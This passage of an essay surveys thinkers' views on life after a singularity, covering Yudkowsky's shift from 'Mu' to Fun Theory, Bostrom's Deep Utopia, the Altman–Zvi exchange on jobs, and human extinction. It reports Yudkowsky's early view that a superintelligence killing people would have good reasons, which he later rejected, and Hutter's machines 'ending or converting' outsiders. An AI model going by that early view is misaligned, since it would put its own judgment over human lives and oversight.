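
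Anyone who made the change would find it hard to describe it to the rest of us. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that people might be able to predict a universe full of pleasure without any idea what the pleasure would feel like.

### From "Mu" to Fun Theory

Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 discussion was the most extreme version of the rupture view. He wrote that singularities "don't leave much of Life As We Know It behind". He argued that people who imagine life afterwards change one thing about today's world and take the rest for granted. But the rest depends on evolution, everyday physics and the way humans compete, and he thought none of these would survive. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or even more than one mind. He answered the question of what life would be like after a singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

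He welcomed this. He thought a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is truly good and would probably act on it, so he would choose the singularity over humanity if he had to. He wrote that if it killed people, its reasons would be so good that those people would agree if they were intelligent enough.

He later rejected this premise. In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), he argued that intelligence alone does not give a mind human values, and that a future shaped by a mind without them would contain almost nothing worthwhile. Losing even one value could be disastrous. For example, a mind that cared about everything people care about except variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. On this view, love and play would survive only if someone managed to build machines that cared about them. He still thought a singularity could end life as we know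 it, but he no longer thought this would be all right.

This left him with the question he had once dismissed. In his "Fun Theory" essays, mostly written in late 2008 and early 2009, he asked what people would do if nothing forced them to do anything. He thought they would need new challenges that got harder as they got more capable, choices with real consequences, and lives that kept improving, since people get used to whatever stays the same. He was more cautious than Pearce about eliminating suffering. He noticed that nobody wants to read a story in which nothing goes wrong, and he leaned towards removing pain that breaks people while keeping some of the trouble that makes life interesting.

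### What would people do all day?

Bostrom took up the same problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that everything has gone well, with machines doing all the work and people governing themselves wisely. He considers the loss of jobs a fairly shallow problem, because people could still raise children, learn languages and keep fit. The deeper problem is that technology might make these activities pointless too. Someone who exercises to be healthy could take a pill instead, and someone who studies Italian could have a machine put it into her brain. A robot might even look after a baby better than its parents can.

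Altman is less worried. He imagines that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think modern jobs are fake, and he hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us but feel important to the people doing them. Zvi replied that machines would do the new jobs too. In the past, people who lost one kind of work could find another that machines could not do, and Altman's comparison holds only if some such work remains.

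Bostrom thinks life could still be good even if people lost the purposes they have now. They could still have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and give themselves artificial purposes, as players do in a game. Other people could also give them purposes that no machine can take over, as when a bride wants her friend to sing at her wedding, even if a robot would sing better.

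Whether this is enough depends on whether a purpose has to be necessary. A mountaineer who spends six days climbing to a summit she could have reached by helicopter does not usually think she has wasted her time. A doctor might think so if she learned that her patients would have recovered just as well without her. People who want to be useful would lose something in Bostrom's utopia that mountaineers would not.

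Technology that acts on the brain could remove the feeling of pointlessness, just as it could remove pain. Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from being in a situation that really is boring. A man who had altered his brain could count blades of grass for a thousand years and be fascinated the whole time. His life is excellent if only feelings matter, but if it also matters what the feelings are about, his life has gone badly wrong in a way he will never notice.

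### If nobody is left

All of these futures still have people in them, but Hutter's outward explosion of computers might not, because he thought it would finish by "ending or converting" the existence of everyone outside. Altman wrote that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything". Zvi answered that some changes are like decapitation, which nobody adapts to, and that people can also die because something more capable takes the resources they need.

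Extinction would end human love, conflict and suffering. It would therefore achieve Pearce's goal of a world without human suffering, which is one reason he also calls for bliss.

Feeling might continue if the machines that replaced people had experiences. They might love one another, or they might compete, as Hutter expected, and hate losing. If they had no experiences, they could build and trade for millions of years without any of it mattering to them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland with no children.
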